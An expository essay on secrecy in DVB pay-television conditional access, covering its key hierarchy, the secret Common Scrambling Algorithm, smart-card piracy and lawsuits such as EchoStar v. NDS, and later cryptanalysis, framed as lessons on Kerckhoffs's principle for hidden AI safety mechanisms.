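# Secrecy and reverse engineering in DVB pay television, and what they imply for hidden AI safety mechanisms

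## What is conditional access, and which parts of it were secret?

Conditional access is the technology that lets only paying subscribers unscramble a broadcast. A satellite signal reaches every dish in its footprint, so an operator cannot withhold it from people who have not paid. Instead, the operator transmits a scrambled version to everyone and gives subscribers the means to unscramble it. In Europe, the digital form of this technology came out of the Digital Video Broadcasting project (DVB), a consortium of broadcasters, manufacturers and public bodies. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of the British Parliament, DVB had about 150 member organisations by July of that year.

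DVB pay television depended on secret keys, as any such system must, but also on secret algorithms and secret card software. Outsiders eventually worked out much of both. Companies that build AI models now face a related choice about how much of their systems to hide. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that the idea of protecting a system by hiding how it works keeps returning in debates about AI, and that computer security has decades of experience with it.

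### From broadcaster to screen

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) drew up a reference model for its members shortly before the first digital services began. *Functional model of a conditional access system* (1995) builds up the system in layers, each of which fixes a weakness in the one below.

The lowest layer of a conditional access system is scrambling. The broadcaster compresses picture and sound, merges them into one stream of data packets and scrambles the packets with a cipher. A descrambler in the receiver reverses this. Scrambling alone is a poor way to sell television, because anyone who owns a descrambler can watch indefinitely.

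The cipher's key is called the control word, and a generator at the broadcaster's end replaces it every 2 to 10 seconds. The EBU gave its typical length at the time as 60 bits. In DVB broadcasts it occupies eight bytes, according to *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009), a paper by Farncombe, a British consultancy that audited pay-TV security. The receiver holds two control words at once, one labelled odd and the other even, and two bits in each packet's unscrambled header indicate which one the descrambler should use. The receiver can load the next control word while the current one is still in use, so the picture does not freeze at the changeover.

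The receiver now needs a steady supply of control words, which the broadcaster cannot send unencrypted. The broadcaster encrypts each one under a longer-lived service key, attaches the conditions for watching the programme, and transmits the result in the same stream as an entitlement control message (ECM). A second type of message, the entitlement management message (EMM), updates what a particular subscriber may watch. The EBU divided the administration between two systems. The subscriber management system holds names and addresses and sends the bills. The subscriber authorisation system handles only card serial numbers, and broadcasts an EMM when the management system reports that a subscriber has paid or stopped paying. It repeats each EMM in a cycle until the message expires. The EBU suggested that messages granting rights last about a month, and allowed messages removing rights to last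 indefinitely.

In the home, the receiver picks both kinds of message out of the stream and passes them to the smart card, a plastic card with its own processor and memory. The card holds secret keys and a record of the subscriber's rights, which it updates from the EMMs. When an ECM arrives, the card checks whether those rights meet the conditions in the message. If they do, the card decrypts the control word and returns it to the receiver, whose descrambler uses it to recover the picture for the next few seconds. Otherwise, the card returns no control word and the programme stays scrambled.

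*Conditional-access systems for digital broadcasting* (2016), a recommendation from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the same arrangement as a chain of three keys. A master key in the receiving device protects a work key, which arrives in an EMM. The work key protects the scrambling key (the ITU's name for the control word), which arrives in an ECM, and the scrambling key protects the programme. Keys further down the chain from the master key expire sooner, and a thief gains less by learning them.

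DVB did not require any protection on the link between the card and the descrambler. Farncombe explained that the consortium chose this so that a receiver could work with any vendor's access system. Its members assumed that a control word stolen at that point would expire before the thief could use it elsewhere. That stopped being true when fast home internet connections made card sharing practical. In card sharing, the control words from one valid card are passed to many receivers over a network.

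### Why DVB standardised the scrambling and left the rest private

DVB chose to standardise only the scrambling and the few labels a receiver needs to navigate the stream, and left vendors to design what happened on the card. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the common part. ETSI's *Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB); Support for use of scrambling and Conditional Access* (1996) limits an entitlement message to 256 bytes and gives it a header that any receiver can recognise, but lets the vendor decide the contents.

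The argument for common scrambling was largely about competition. If every receiver contains the same descrambler, a household needs only one box, and a vendor cannot tie an operator to hardware that works only with that vendor's access system. A common scrambler also makes SimulCrypt possible, in which a broadcaster scrambles a programme once and sends a separate set of entitlement messages for each vendor's cards. Each set lets its cards recover the same control word. The EBU compared this to a large house with several front doors, each with its own lock. In October 1995 the European Union required the common algorithm in all consumer equipment that could descramble digital television.

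The usual argument for keeping the access systems separate was that it would limit piracy. Ian Taylor, the British minister responsible for broadcasting technology, told Parliament that DVB saw proprietary systems as the most practicable way to counter piracy. In *The New European Digital Video Broadcast (DVB) Standard*, the computer scientist Markus Kuhn (1996) also named the fear of piracy, particularly of cloned cards, as a primary reason the consortium had no common encryption. The argument makes sense, because a pirate who breaks one of several systems has not broken the others, and an operator whose system has failed can buy a different one.

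Companies also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Kuhn wrote on a slide in his talk, *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, that standardising the complete access system was "politically not possible". According to Farncombe, some pay-TV operators had opposed even the limited common scheme. In Germany in 1996, the media groups Kirch and Bertelsmann were each preparing a decoder that would not work with the other's channels. Kuhn complained that a viewer who wanted both packages would have to buy two boxes. A company in that position has reasons unrelated to piracy for keeping its access system private. It is hard to say now how much each motive mattered.

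DVB designed the common interface to let a shared receiver work with private access systems. It is a slot of the kind then found in laptop computers, and it accepts a conditional access module (CAM), the unit between smart card and receiver that handles decryption. When a viewer uses a CAM, it also does the unscrambling that the receiver would otherwise do. The receiver sends the entire stream through the module, which obtains the control word, normally from an optional smart card. The module then unscrambles the selected programme and returns the stream with all other packets unchanged. A separate connection carries commands, such as one to display a message on the screen. European law required an open interface socket on every television set with a screen larger than 42 centimetres, according to *Adoption of TV Standards Directive marks breakthrough for digital and wide-screen television*,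 an announcement from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

The European standards body CENELEC published the interface publicly in its *Common Interface Specification for Conditional Access* (1997). The specification does not define how a module should decide who may watch, and its introduction records a decision that the access system "need not be standardised". The designers placed the interface where, as the EBU pointed out, no secret access data crosses it, so publishing it did not reveal the access system's secrets.

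### What stayed hidden

The most widely distributed secret was the Common Scrambling Algorithm (CSA), the cipher shared by all DVB receivers. Four companies developed it, and ETSI became its custodian, releasing the specification only to firms that signed a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms in ETSI's *Certain Terms Governing the Distribution Agreements of the Common Scrambling Algorithm*, an applicant had to be able to use the information and must not have taken part in piracy. All licensees signed the same text. They paid only a nominal royalty, meant to keep receivers cheap, and in exchange had to help defend the algorithm and fight piracy. The agreement for descrambling took effect in August 1995 and the one for scrambling in January 1996.

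The designers also chose a cipher that needed so much processing power that computers of the time could not run it without a dedicated chip. According to Farncombe, this was meant to keep premium television off personal computers, which the industry did not trust, and to make the algorithm harder to reverse-engineer (reconstruct from the finished product).

The general structure of the CSA was public by 1996, when Kuhn reported that it combined a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size chunks, with a stream cipher, which encrypts it continuously. He listed the specification among the other DVB standards but remarked that it "will probably never be available publicly". The details came out in 2002, but access to the official specification remained restricted. ETSI now refers applicants to Sisvel, an Italian licensing company, whose *Conditions and procedure for obtaining DVB CSA2 algorithm*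 (2023) still required manufacturers to sign a non-disclosure agreement and pay €4,600 before receiving the specification. ETSI's *DVB CSA3 Descrambling System Licence* similarly restricts the successor cipher, CSA3, to "bona fide users".

Each vendor of access systems kept its own algorithms secret, along with the card software that ran them. These algorithms turned entitlement messages back into control words and viewing rights. Anyone with a receiver could record the messages, but couldn't interpret them without the vendor's algorithms and keys. Vendors didn't have to show their designs to dozens of licensed manufacturers, as the owners of the CSA did, but they had to put a working copy on the cards that operators posted to all subscribers, including pirates.

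The keys were also secret, from the control word up to the keys stored in individual cards. The secret parts differed greatly in how many people's equipment depended on each, and in what it took to replace it after a leak.

| Secret | Equipment that shared it | What a replacement required |
|---|---|---|
| Control word | Every receiver showing the channel | Nothing special: the broadcaster changed it every few seconds |
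| Service or work key | The cards of all subscribers to a service, or of a group of them | A new key, sent over the air |
| Key of one card | That card alone | A new card |
| Vendor's algorithms and card software | Every card of that generation | A switch over the air if the card already held a substitute, otherwise new cards |
| Common Scrambling Algorithm | Every DVB receiver | A new descrambling chip in every receiver |

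### Secret keys and secret designs

An operator who suspects that a key has leaked can pick a new one, because a key is a number and the system works equally well with another. Replacing a secret design means changing the system itself. Farncombe's example was CSA3, which DVB specified in 2008. By October 2009 it had barely reached the newest chips, and it could not be effective until every decoder contained it.

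The EBU recommended that card software hold two algorithms and a date for switching from the first to the second. An operator could change the date over the air and so retire the first algorithm without posting new cards, provided no one had already opened a card and found both algorithms.

The most awkward secrets are those held in every copy of a device, because opening one copy exposes all of them. Kuhn called these "global secrets". The CSA was a global secret by design, since it was meant to be the same everywhere.

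Cryptographers had a rule about this long before television. In January 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military telegraph cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article for a French military journal. Fabien Petitcolas (2023) gives them in English in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. The second and most famous is that the system must not require secrecy, and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put it more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim.

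Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that users be able to remember the keys without writing them down and change them easily, gets less attention but matters just as much for pay television. Petitcolas takes the second and third requirements together to mean that every secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. By that standard, the control word is close to an ideal secret, while the CSA is close to the opposite.

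Kerckhoffs's principle requires a designer to assume that the enemy has the design. The designer may still keep it secret, but the system's security must not depend on that secrecy. ETSI's 1996 report described the CSA as built to resist piracy over a long period and "thus" full of sensitive information. Kerckhoffs would have drawn the opposite conclusion, that a cipher strong enough to last should remain secure even when its design is known. The ITU later moved closer to his view and recommended a well-tested cipher chosen from international standards, though one of the example systems it listed still used the CSA.

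The practice Kerckhoffs warned against is called security through obscurity, which means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. People use the phrase in two senses, and arguments about it often go wrong because each side has a different one in mind. In the narrow sense, the attacker's ignorance is the main or only protection, so little protection remains once the attacker learns how the system works. In the wide sense, obscurity is one layer among several, added to defences that would hold without it. Hall and colleagues reject obscurity in the narrow sense but accept that, if a designer has taken every other precaution, having to discover how the system works may make an attack harder. They also caution that hiding a design can give its owners a false sense of security and prevents the outside scrutiny that would have found its flaws.

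DVB's own account of the CSA fits the wide sense, in which secrecy is an extra layer, because the cipher also had a key that changed every few seconds. But whether a hidden design is an extra layer or the only protection depends on how secure the system would be if the design were disclosed. Outsiders cannot check that while the design stays secret, and even its owners may be guessing.

### Four terms from AI

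A safety filter blocks harmful requests to an AI model or harmful outputs from it. It can be a set of rules or a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories such as acceptable and dangerous. The filter usually runs alongside the model, and its developer can update it without changing the model.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message in the model's input. It is ordinary text that the developer can rewrite at any time.

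Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how a model responds to its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to behave differently. The developer has no equivalent of a new control word that would make a stolen copy useless.

A held-out evaluation is a test whose questions or scoring rules the testers withhold from the model and usually from the public. They do this because a model that was trained on the questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers.

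## How were pay-TV smart cards opened, and which systems held out?

Pay-TV pirates concentrated on the smart card because it controlled whether a customer could watch a scrambled channel. The trade called almost any success against a card a "hack", but the word covered very different results. Pirates could learn the design, meaning the algorithms and software on the card. They could learn keys, and anyone with both the design and the keys could manufacture a working card. They could take control of a genuine card and make it grant rights that its owner had not bought. Or they could obtain only the control words that a subscriber's card produced, without learning anything about the card itself.

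### VideoCrypt, the analogue predecessor

Pirates and vendors had already gone through several rounds of attack and response before DVB services began. VideoCrypt protected the analogue channels of BSkyB, the British satellite broadcaster. Its cards came from News Datacom (later NDS), an Israeli company owned by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), classes VideoCrypt as a hybrid because the picture was analogue but a smart card controlled access digitally, much as DVB cards did later. The designers of such systems put the expensive scrambling circuits into a long-lived receiver chip, and put the functions they might have to change after a hack into a cheap card. Anderson points out that having to replace the receivers after every hack would have made the economics much less attractive.

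By 1994 British pirates had a thriving trade in counterfeit BSkyB cards, according to Neil Chenoweth's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (*Australian Financial Review*, 2002). A former employee blamed cost-cutting. Adi Shamir, one of the founders of modern cryptography, designed the encryption algorithm, but the early cards did not contain all of it. An independent reviewer might have caught this omission before the pirates did.

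BSkyB replaced its cards several times, and Kuhn described three of the generations in his slides. For the ninth, the designers dropped the previous algorithm and wrote parts of the new software in deliberately obscure code, hoping that pirates would struggle to understand it and move it to another processor. Kuhn concluded that such tricks were "successful for only a few days". This is a practitioner's judgement without measurements, but he was well placed to make it because he ran a user group for people who studied these systems. The tenth card added a custom chip, which gave BSkyB at least six months with almost no piracy before counterfeit versions appeared in 1996.

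Special hardware therefore delayed pirates by months, compared with days for obscure programming. But Kuhn thought pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they expected a million dollars in profit.

He recommended more flexible key management instead, and cited Kerckhoffs's principle. In his example, the operator creates 300 keys in 10 rows of 30. Each card holds one key from each row, and the operator can use any of the 300 to send new session keys. If pirates open 20 cards, the chance that they have exposed any particular key is 1 − (29/30)^20, or about 49%. The operator stops using the exposed keys. It has to replace a genuine card only if the pirates have exposed all ten of that card's keys, and the chance of that is 0.49^10, or about 0.08%. An operator with a million subscribers would have to replace about 800 cards.

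By the same formula, pirates who opened 100 cards would force the operator to replace 71% of the rest. But publishing the scheme's design would not weaken it, because the protection comes from the number of keys and the cost of opening each card.

VideoCrypt also had a weakness that no new card could fix. In 1995 Kuhn reconstructed the picture from the scrambled broadcast without any secret from the card. Doing this in real time took a university supercomputer at first, according to Anderson, but by 2000 a PC could do it. The digital systems that followed prevented this attack by encrypting the whole video stream. Pirates then needed control words, and the card was the obvious place to get them.

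### Mediaguard and Canal+ v. NDS

Canal+ Technologies, part of the French media group Vivendi Universal, introduced the Mediaguard system, also known as SECA, in 1996. On 26 March 1999 a file containing code from the Mediaguard card appeared on DR7.com, a Canadian hacker's website. Counterfeit cards flooded the Italian market late that year. Chenoweth reports that the head of security at Canal+ took until mid-2001 to trace the counterfeits to the file.

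The code was a global secret, so one file in Canada could supply counterfeiters across Europe. Italy suffered most. *AEPOC Wants Tougher Sanctions For Pirates* (2003), in the trade publication Satellite Today, reported an estimate of over a million illegal viewers there. Tech Monitor's *The threat of piracy* reported that Italy may at one time have had more illegal viewers of digital satellite television than subscribers, and that Canal+ Technologies had to replace 6.5 million cards in Spain, Poland and Italy. In Britain about 100,000 counterfeit cards were in circulation, and ITV Digital, which used the same system, said it had lost £100 million to piracy. The law firm Pinsent Masons relayed both figures in *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*.

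Buyers were often ordinary families. In Satellite Today's *Smart Card Vendors Step Up War On Pirates* (2002), Davide Rossi, who ran the industry's anti-piracy association AEPOC, described a father of two being offered a choice between a legal and an illegal card in a shop. The Italian operator Telepiù ended its contracts with more than 1,000 dealers because it suspected them of selling pirate cards. In the same article, François Carayol, the head of Canal+ Technologies, said that Mediaguard came out in 1996 and that pirates beat it in late 2000 and 2001, "so, it took four years".

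Carayol was introducing a new card at the time. Two months later, in March 2002, his company, Canal+, sued NDS in California for more than $1 billion and gave a less flattering chronology. It alleged that NDS engineers in Israel had extracted the Mediaguard code in 1998 and that NDS had published it in 1999. If those dates are right, the design stayed secret for about two years and was public after three.

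NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless", Next TV's *Canal Plus* reported. NDS's president, Abe Peled, said that pirates had targeted Canal+ from early 1998 and had succeeded without help. He blamed inferior technology and said Canal+ was using the lawsuit as leverage in merger talks. Canal+ had sworn statements supporting its case. In one, a consultant who had worked for NDS said he recognised the posted file as a summary of code that NDS's laboratory in Haifa had extracted. But an NDS manager swore that he had never had the file.

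No court tested these statements. Vivendi sold Telepiù to Telecom Italia and News Corporation, which owned NDS, for €871 million, and Canal+ dropped its suit once the sale was complete, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*. Murdoch had made ending the litigation a condition of the purchase, according to the trade report *Canal+, NDS battle comes to a close*. In 2012 the BBC programme *Panorama* revived the allegations, saying it had emails showing that NDS executives knew of and supported the leaking of codes. NDS denied it again, as Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* reports, and it remains unproven who gave the file to DR7.com.

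### EchoStar v. NDS

A second lawsuit against NDS did reach a jury. It concerned EchoStar, the American satellite broadcaster behind Dish Network. EchoStar used DVB transmissions and Nagravision cards from NagraStar, its joint venture with the Swiss company Kudelski. NDS supplied EchoStar's rival DirecTV.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the reverse engineering of an EchoStar card in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008). In the late 1990s pirates were doing substantial damage to NDS's own cards, and NDS hired a well-known hacker to help combat them. Two other NDS employees reverse-engineered an EchoStar card and wrote a report on its vulnerabilities. In November 2000 the hacker saw claims online about a way to receive EchoStar's channels without paying, and tested them in front of his supervisor. The next month, an unknown person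 posted a method for reverse-engineering the EchoStar card. EchoStar then spent $94.6 million replacing all its cards of that type. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) reported that there were more than 9 million of them, which makes the cost roughly $10 a card.

EchoStar sued in 2003, arguing that NDS was behind the December posting and so responsible for the cost of the new cards. It claimed nearly $2 billion. After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury found that NDS was not responsible for the posting, but that it had broken the law by intercepting EchoStar's signal in the November test. For that single interception, the jury set actual damages at $45.69 and statutory damages at $1,500.

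Both companies claimed victory. NDS said the verdict validated its view that "inferior technology" from Kudelski had caused the piracy, but the verdict did not establish this. The jury rejected EchoStar's theory about who posted the method, and no claim required it to judge the quality of Kudelski's cards.

The legal fees were far larger than the damages. The trial judge awarded fees to both sides, about $13 million to EchoStar and $9 million to NDS. In August 2010 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed this decision in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010). It held that the case had been about the December posting, that the test was incidental, and that NDS had therefore won. It awarded NDS $17.9 million in fees and EchoStar none.

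The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2012. The amended judgment that February, also titled *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2012), gave EchoStar $1,922.01 in damages and restitution, and a permanent injunction barring NDS from receiving its signal without authorisation. In March, EchoStar paid NDS $18.9 million to cover fees, costs and interest, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*.

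The court record does not identify who wrote the posting, but it does establish that a competitor's engineers had studied the card successfully. A secret design had to withstand companies with professional laboratories as well as hobbyists and criminal gangs.

### Other systems, and how good the evidence is

Germany's main pay-TV operator, Premiere, had to abandon one vendor's cards and later replace another's. In the 1990s it used Betacrypt. The media group Kirch licensed Betacrypt's access technology through a company it owned jointly with the vendor Irdeto, according to a European Commission merger document (1998). In November 1999 the German magazine *Focus* reported that hackers had put several operators' decryption codes online. According to a summary of the report in Satellite Today (1999), dealers were writing the codes onto original cards and selling the cards, which could then receive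 channels including Premiere's. One Bavarian dealer made more than DM30,000 (about €15,000) in a month.

Premiere, which had 2.7 million subscribers, moved to Nagravision in 2003. The Kudelski Group (2003) announced in October that it had completed the new system, including an exchange of cards. When reports of piracy emerged later, Kudelski's president, André Kudelski, firmly denied that anyone had hacked the system. He told the journalist Chris Forrester that what was happening in Germany was "perfectly normal", and that the cards had worked for more than two years without an attack. In February 2008, however, Premiere announced a major breach. Satellite Today's *Germany's Premiere Fights Security Breach* (2008) reported that pirates had got round the encryption with modified receivers. That July, Satellite Today (2008) reported that, according to Premiere's programming chief, piracy had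 hurt the business since the 2007 Christmas season, slowing the growth of both revenue and subscriber numbers. Premiere responded with another generation of Nagravision cards and a second access system from NDS.

The evidence about Viaccess, a system from France Télécom, is less specific. The Nordic operator Viasat used it. In Satellite Today's *NDS Hopes To Bounce Back After Tough Year* (2003), Peled said Viasat had publicly acknowledged a big problem, but he was trying to win Viasat's business at the time. Tech Monitor partly supports him, reporting that Viasat had "long suffered from high levels of piracy" and was replacing its system with NDS's VideoGuard. Neither account establishes when the first break happened or whether pirates had obtained the design, the keys or both.

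Irdeto clearly faced piracy too. In early 2002 it had 21 legal proceedings under way and evidence for 31 more, and it had closed about 400 websites in ten months. These figures measure enforcement but give no date for a break. For Conax, Cryptoworks and PowerVu, the public evidence seems to be mostly hobbyists' accounts, without the court findings or operators' statements that exist for Mediaguard and Nagravision. The table therefore omits them, along with Viaccess.

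| System and operator | Launch | First documented break | Loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrypt, BSkyB (hybrid) | About 1989 | Counterfeit cards on sale by 1994 | Design and keys | New cards, then a digital service |
| NDS cards, DirecTV (not DVB) | 1994 | Arrests for piracy in 1996 | Design and keys, later control of the card | Several new generations of cards |
| Mediaguard, Canal+ and others | 1996 | Card code online in March 1999 | Design, then enough keys for counterfeit cards | 6.5 million new cards |
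| Betacrypt, Premiere | 1996 | Press report in November 1999 | Keys and control of the card | Nagravision cards in 2003 |
| Nagravision, EchoStar | 1996 | Piracy by 1998, method online in December 2000 | Design and keys | More than 9 million new cards |
| Nagravision, Premiere | 2003 | Operator's announcement in February 2008 | Probably design and keys | New cards and a second vendor |
| VideoGuard, BSkyB | 1998 | No public break of the card, but control words on sale by 2014 | Part of the design, and control words | Periodic replacement of cards |
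| DigiCipher 2, North America (not DVB) | By 2001 | Conference talk in 2016 | Design | None published |

Some entries under "Loss" are inferences from what pirates sold. For example, a working counterfeit card implies that its maker had both the algorithm and usable keys, even if no operator ever said so. The dates are the earliest that public evidence supports, and pirates probably first succeeded in private before then.

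### From pirate cards to CAM emulators

Pirate cards were physical products, so somebody had to buy blank cards, program them and sell them through a dealer. Customers then needed a new program whenever the operator sent a successful countermeasure. Rossi estimated in 2002 that Europeans had spent €1 billion on pirate cards, modified cards and the equipment to make them.

A CAM emulator is software that does the same job as a counterfeit card and depends on the same secrets. It runs inside the receiver and imitates both the conditional access module and the smart card. Copying the program costs nothing, and its author can distribute it to anyone with a suitable receiver. If the operator changes a key and pirates find the new one, users can download it instead of going through dealers and market stalls, as they once had to.

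Receivers sold for watching free channels made this easy, since their owners could load new software into them. In January 2010 a Florida federal court ordered Robert Ward to pay $51 million for posting software that let such receivers show Dish Network's programmes. The judge held that damages should depend on how many people had downloaded the software, according to Satellite Today's *Dish Network, EchoStar, NagraStar Win $51 Million in Anti-Piracy Lawsuit* (2010). Loeb & Loeb's *Dish Networks LLC, et al. v. Ward* (2010) explains that the court also applied laws about pirate equipment to the software, holding that it was both a "device" and "equipment" under the Communications Act.

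The modified receivers that troubled Premiere were part of the same shift. In September 2008 Kudelski announced that a German court had ruled against a company dealing in free-to-air receivers. The court found the receivers illegal because of the electronics inside them, even though they also received free programmes. If the company disobeyed the ruling, it faced a fine of up to €250,000 or prison for its executives, according to Advanced Television's *Kudelski claims Europe piracy victory* (2008).

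Emulators were useless against a card whose algorithms and keys stayed inside it. When vendors managed to issue such cards, pirates turned to card sharing, which required neither the algorithms nor the keys. *Inhibiting Card Sharing Attacks* (Tunstall, Markantonakis and Mayes, 2006) was already dealing with defences against it. The European Commission (2008) later conceded that the piracy its rules were meant to combat "adapts extremely well to technological progress".

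### Did most systems fall?

Nobody appears to have published a count that would show what share of pay-TV systems pirates broke. Popular accounts often say it was most or nearly all of them. An early example is the 1999 *Focus* report, which made the claim about most of Europe's major operators.

ESA's *Final Presentation on Conditional Access Systems* (2003) describes a study that the agency launched because of "a sharp increase in the level of piracy". The study examined how hackers had exploited weaknesses in existing systems and gathered broadcasters' and vendors' views on what needed to improve. The industry mostly measured financial losses. Laura Fullton's *Overview of Worldwide Pay TV Piracy Countermeasures* (2003), a presentation for Nagravision to Hong Kong's legislature, estimated that European losses grew from €200 million in 1996 to €1 billion a year by 2003, despite the conversion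 to digital television.

These sums are a poor guide to how many systems had failed. Fullton's €1 billion was an estimate of losses, while Rossi's was what customers had spent on pirate equipment, so the two need not match. Both speakers represented an industry that wanted stronger laws or had new cards to sell. Even an accurate total could come from a few badly compromised operators.

Whether "most" systems fell depends on whether one counts vendors, operators or card generations. Five vendors were prominent in Europe in the early 2000s: Canal+ Technologies, Kudelski, Irdeto, Viaccess and NDS. Each had at least one operator somewhere in the world with a serious piracy problem, if Betacrypt counts as Irdeto's technology, so by vendor "most" is if anything too weak. Counting by operator gives a less certain result, because most of the good evidence comes from a few large companies that went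 to court or had shareholders to inform. Counting by card generation would be the most useful, since a new card often contained a largely new design, but vendors did not publish lists of their generations or when each one failed.

A public count would also miss some cases, because people who opened a card without selling copies or telling anyone would go unnoticed, and vendors had little reason to publicise a failure. On the available evidence, every leading vendor in Europe lost control of at least one important system. This does not mean that most channels were open to pirates most of the time. Satellite Today put the average life of a system in 2002 at about four years, and Nagravision lasted about that long at Premiere, from late 2003 to the beginning of 2008.

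### VideoGuard and DigiCipher 2

VideoGuard is the best-known exception among the systems that DVB operators used. NDS introduced it in Britain in 1998, with BSkyB's digital service. Its present owner, Synamedia, advertised it in *VideoGuard Broadcast Security* (2019) as "un-hacked for the longest period in the industry". A second brochure with the same title, *VideoGuard Broadcast Security* (2020), cited a 15-year record. That record goes back only to 2005, so it does not cover the system's early years.

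James Healey, an equity analyst, gave the claim some outside support in 2002 when he said he had not come across a significant piracy problem at NDS apart from DirecTV. DirecTV was an important exception because it was one of NDS's largest customers. According to Chenoweth, its problems were so severe by 1998 that it gave NDS formal notice that it was considering Nagravision instead. The security record therefore applies to VideoGuard as BSkyB and some other operators used it, but not to every card that NDS designed.

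Even in Britain, outsiders learned enough about VideoGuard to write CAM emulators that let a genuine subscriber's card run in a receiver BSkyB had not approved. BSkyB's replacement cards of 2009 were believed to prevent this. By 2014 sellers were offering BSkyB's channels for as little as £10 a month through card sharing, which passes control words from a genuine card to other receivers. But there is no public evidence that anyone extracted the card's keys and sold counterfeits, as pirates had done with Mediaguard.

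Peled's explanation, given in Satellite Today in 2003, was that NDS ordered chips no other company could buy, replaced cards regularly and employed investigators to disrupt the pirates. He particularly emphasized how NDS used algorithms. He said that competitors encrypted control words with standard algorithms and distributed keys, while NDS's cards instead generated the control words with a secret algorithm, which NDS could modify over the air so that pirates had to start studying it again.

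This is nearly the opposite of Kuhn's advice to stop relying on unusual code and manage keys better, and NDS had the stronger record in Europe. But NDS had changed several things at once, so an operator cannot tell from the result whether the secret algorithm was what kept pirates out. Spending may also have mattered, as NDS put about £65 million into research and development in the year to June 2001. It also customised the system for each operator, so a break at one did not automatically open the others, and it separated the staff who designed the card's hardware from those who wrote its software. In answer to the Canal+ lawsuit, Peled said, "All smart cards can be hacked if left in the field long enough," and gave this as the reason NDS planned to replace its cards periodically.

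DigiCipher 2, a system outside DVB, lasted at least as long. Cable and satellite operators used it in millions of receivers across North America. The security researcher Chris Gerlinsky presented a successful attack on it in *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?* (2016), a talk he gave at a conference in Montreal in June 2016 and again that December at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. The December abstract described the systems as having "remained secure after 15+ years in use".

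CCC's listing for *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?* called the talk a case study of "low-cost techniques used by an individual hacker". There are three possible explanations for why DigiCipher 2 had gone fifteen years without a public break. Such techniques may have been expensive or unavailable when the system was new, in which case the design did resist the attackers of its time. Few capable people may have tried, or someone may have succeeded earlier and told nobody.

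## Did the common scrambling algorithm fail once it was public?

The Common Scrambling Algorithm (CSA) did not fail when its design became public in 2002. Nine years passed before anyone published a practical attack, which worked because many broadcasters used short keys. Meanwhile, pirates turned to card sharing, which did not require knowing how the cipher worked.

The CSA is a clearer test of secrecy than most smart cards because its design became public without any keys. Pirates who opened a card often got both, so it is hard to tell which loss caused the damage. Broadcasters using the CSA kept changing the control word every few seconds, and someone who knew the whole algorithm still could not predict the next control word.

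### Eight years of secrecy

DVB's steering board approved the cipher in May 1994. ETSI's *Content Scrambling Algorithms for DVB-IPTV Services using MPEG2 Transport Streams* (2013) gives the cipher's intended life as at least ten years. While the cipher ran only in dedicated chips, outsiders had no software to reverse-engineer.

*Breaking DVB-CSA*, by Tews, Wälde and Weiner, lists an ETSI report on scrambling, a published article on building a scrambler chip and a patent application. These outlined the cipher but left out details such as its S-box, a fixed table the cipher uses to replace one value with another. Without the S-box, nobody could write a working version.

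In 2002 a program called FreeDec appeared on the internet and ran the CSA in software. Its author had released only the machine code, but other people reconstructed the missing details from it and published them. *Improved Cryptanalysis of the Common Scrambling Algorithm Stream Cipher* (Simpson, Henricksen and Yap, 2009) gives the same account. This one program ended the secrecy everywhere, but neither paper explains how FreeDec's author had learned the algorithm. Someone may have read it out of a chip, which a non-disclosure agreement can't prevent, or a licensee may have leaked the specification, which can happen however hard the chip is to read.

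The official specification stayed confidential anyway. In March 2020, Sisvel announced that it had taken over from ETSI as custodian of the algorithms (Sisvel, 2020). Sisvel can take up to 60 days to decide whether to accept an applicant.

A manufacturer that has read the leaked cipher online may still want a licence, because the licence grants rights to the owners' intellectual property as well as access to the specification. Sisvel's *About DVB-CSA* lists that property as belonging to Irdeto, Synamedia and Viaccess-Orca. A leak also might not release a licensee from its promise of confidentiality. The ETSI licence for the successor cipher, CSA3, exempts information that is "generally and rightfully known to the public", but the licensee has to prove that the exemption applies. The owners could argue that leaked details, though generally known, are not rightfully known.

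### What cryptographers found

Academic study began in 2003 with a paper by Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Kai Wirt. They examined the stream cipher, one of the CSA's two layers, and claimed to recover its internal state in fewer than 2^45 steps. Trying every 64-bit key would take 2^64 steps, about 500,000 times as many. They based the claim on an experiment in which they started the cipher at random 10,000 times. They reported that in 98.4% of these runs, one of the cipher's components settled into a short repeating cycle, which left an attacker few possibilities to check.

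Six years later Simpson and colleagues proved that the component could not behave as described, and then mapped its cycles by computer. They found nine, the shortest more than 300 million steps long. Without the supposed short cycles, the attack needed about 2^70.7 steps, roughly a hundred times as many as trying every key. They also corrected several mistakes in the earlier paper's description of the cipher.

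The first published attack was a false alarm. An operator who believed it in 2003 could have started planning an expensive replacement for the cipher. Simpson and colleagues could correct the mistake because they had the cipher's details and could repeat the work. If the algorithm had still been secret, only licensees could have checked the claim, and they had promised not to discuss what they knew.

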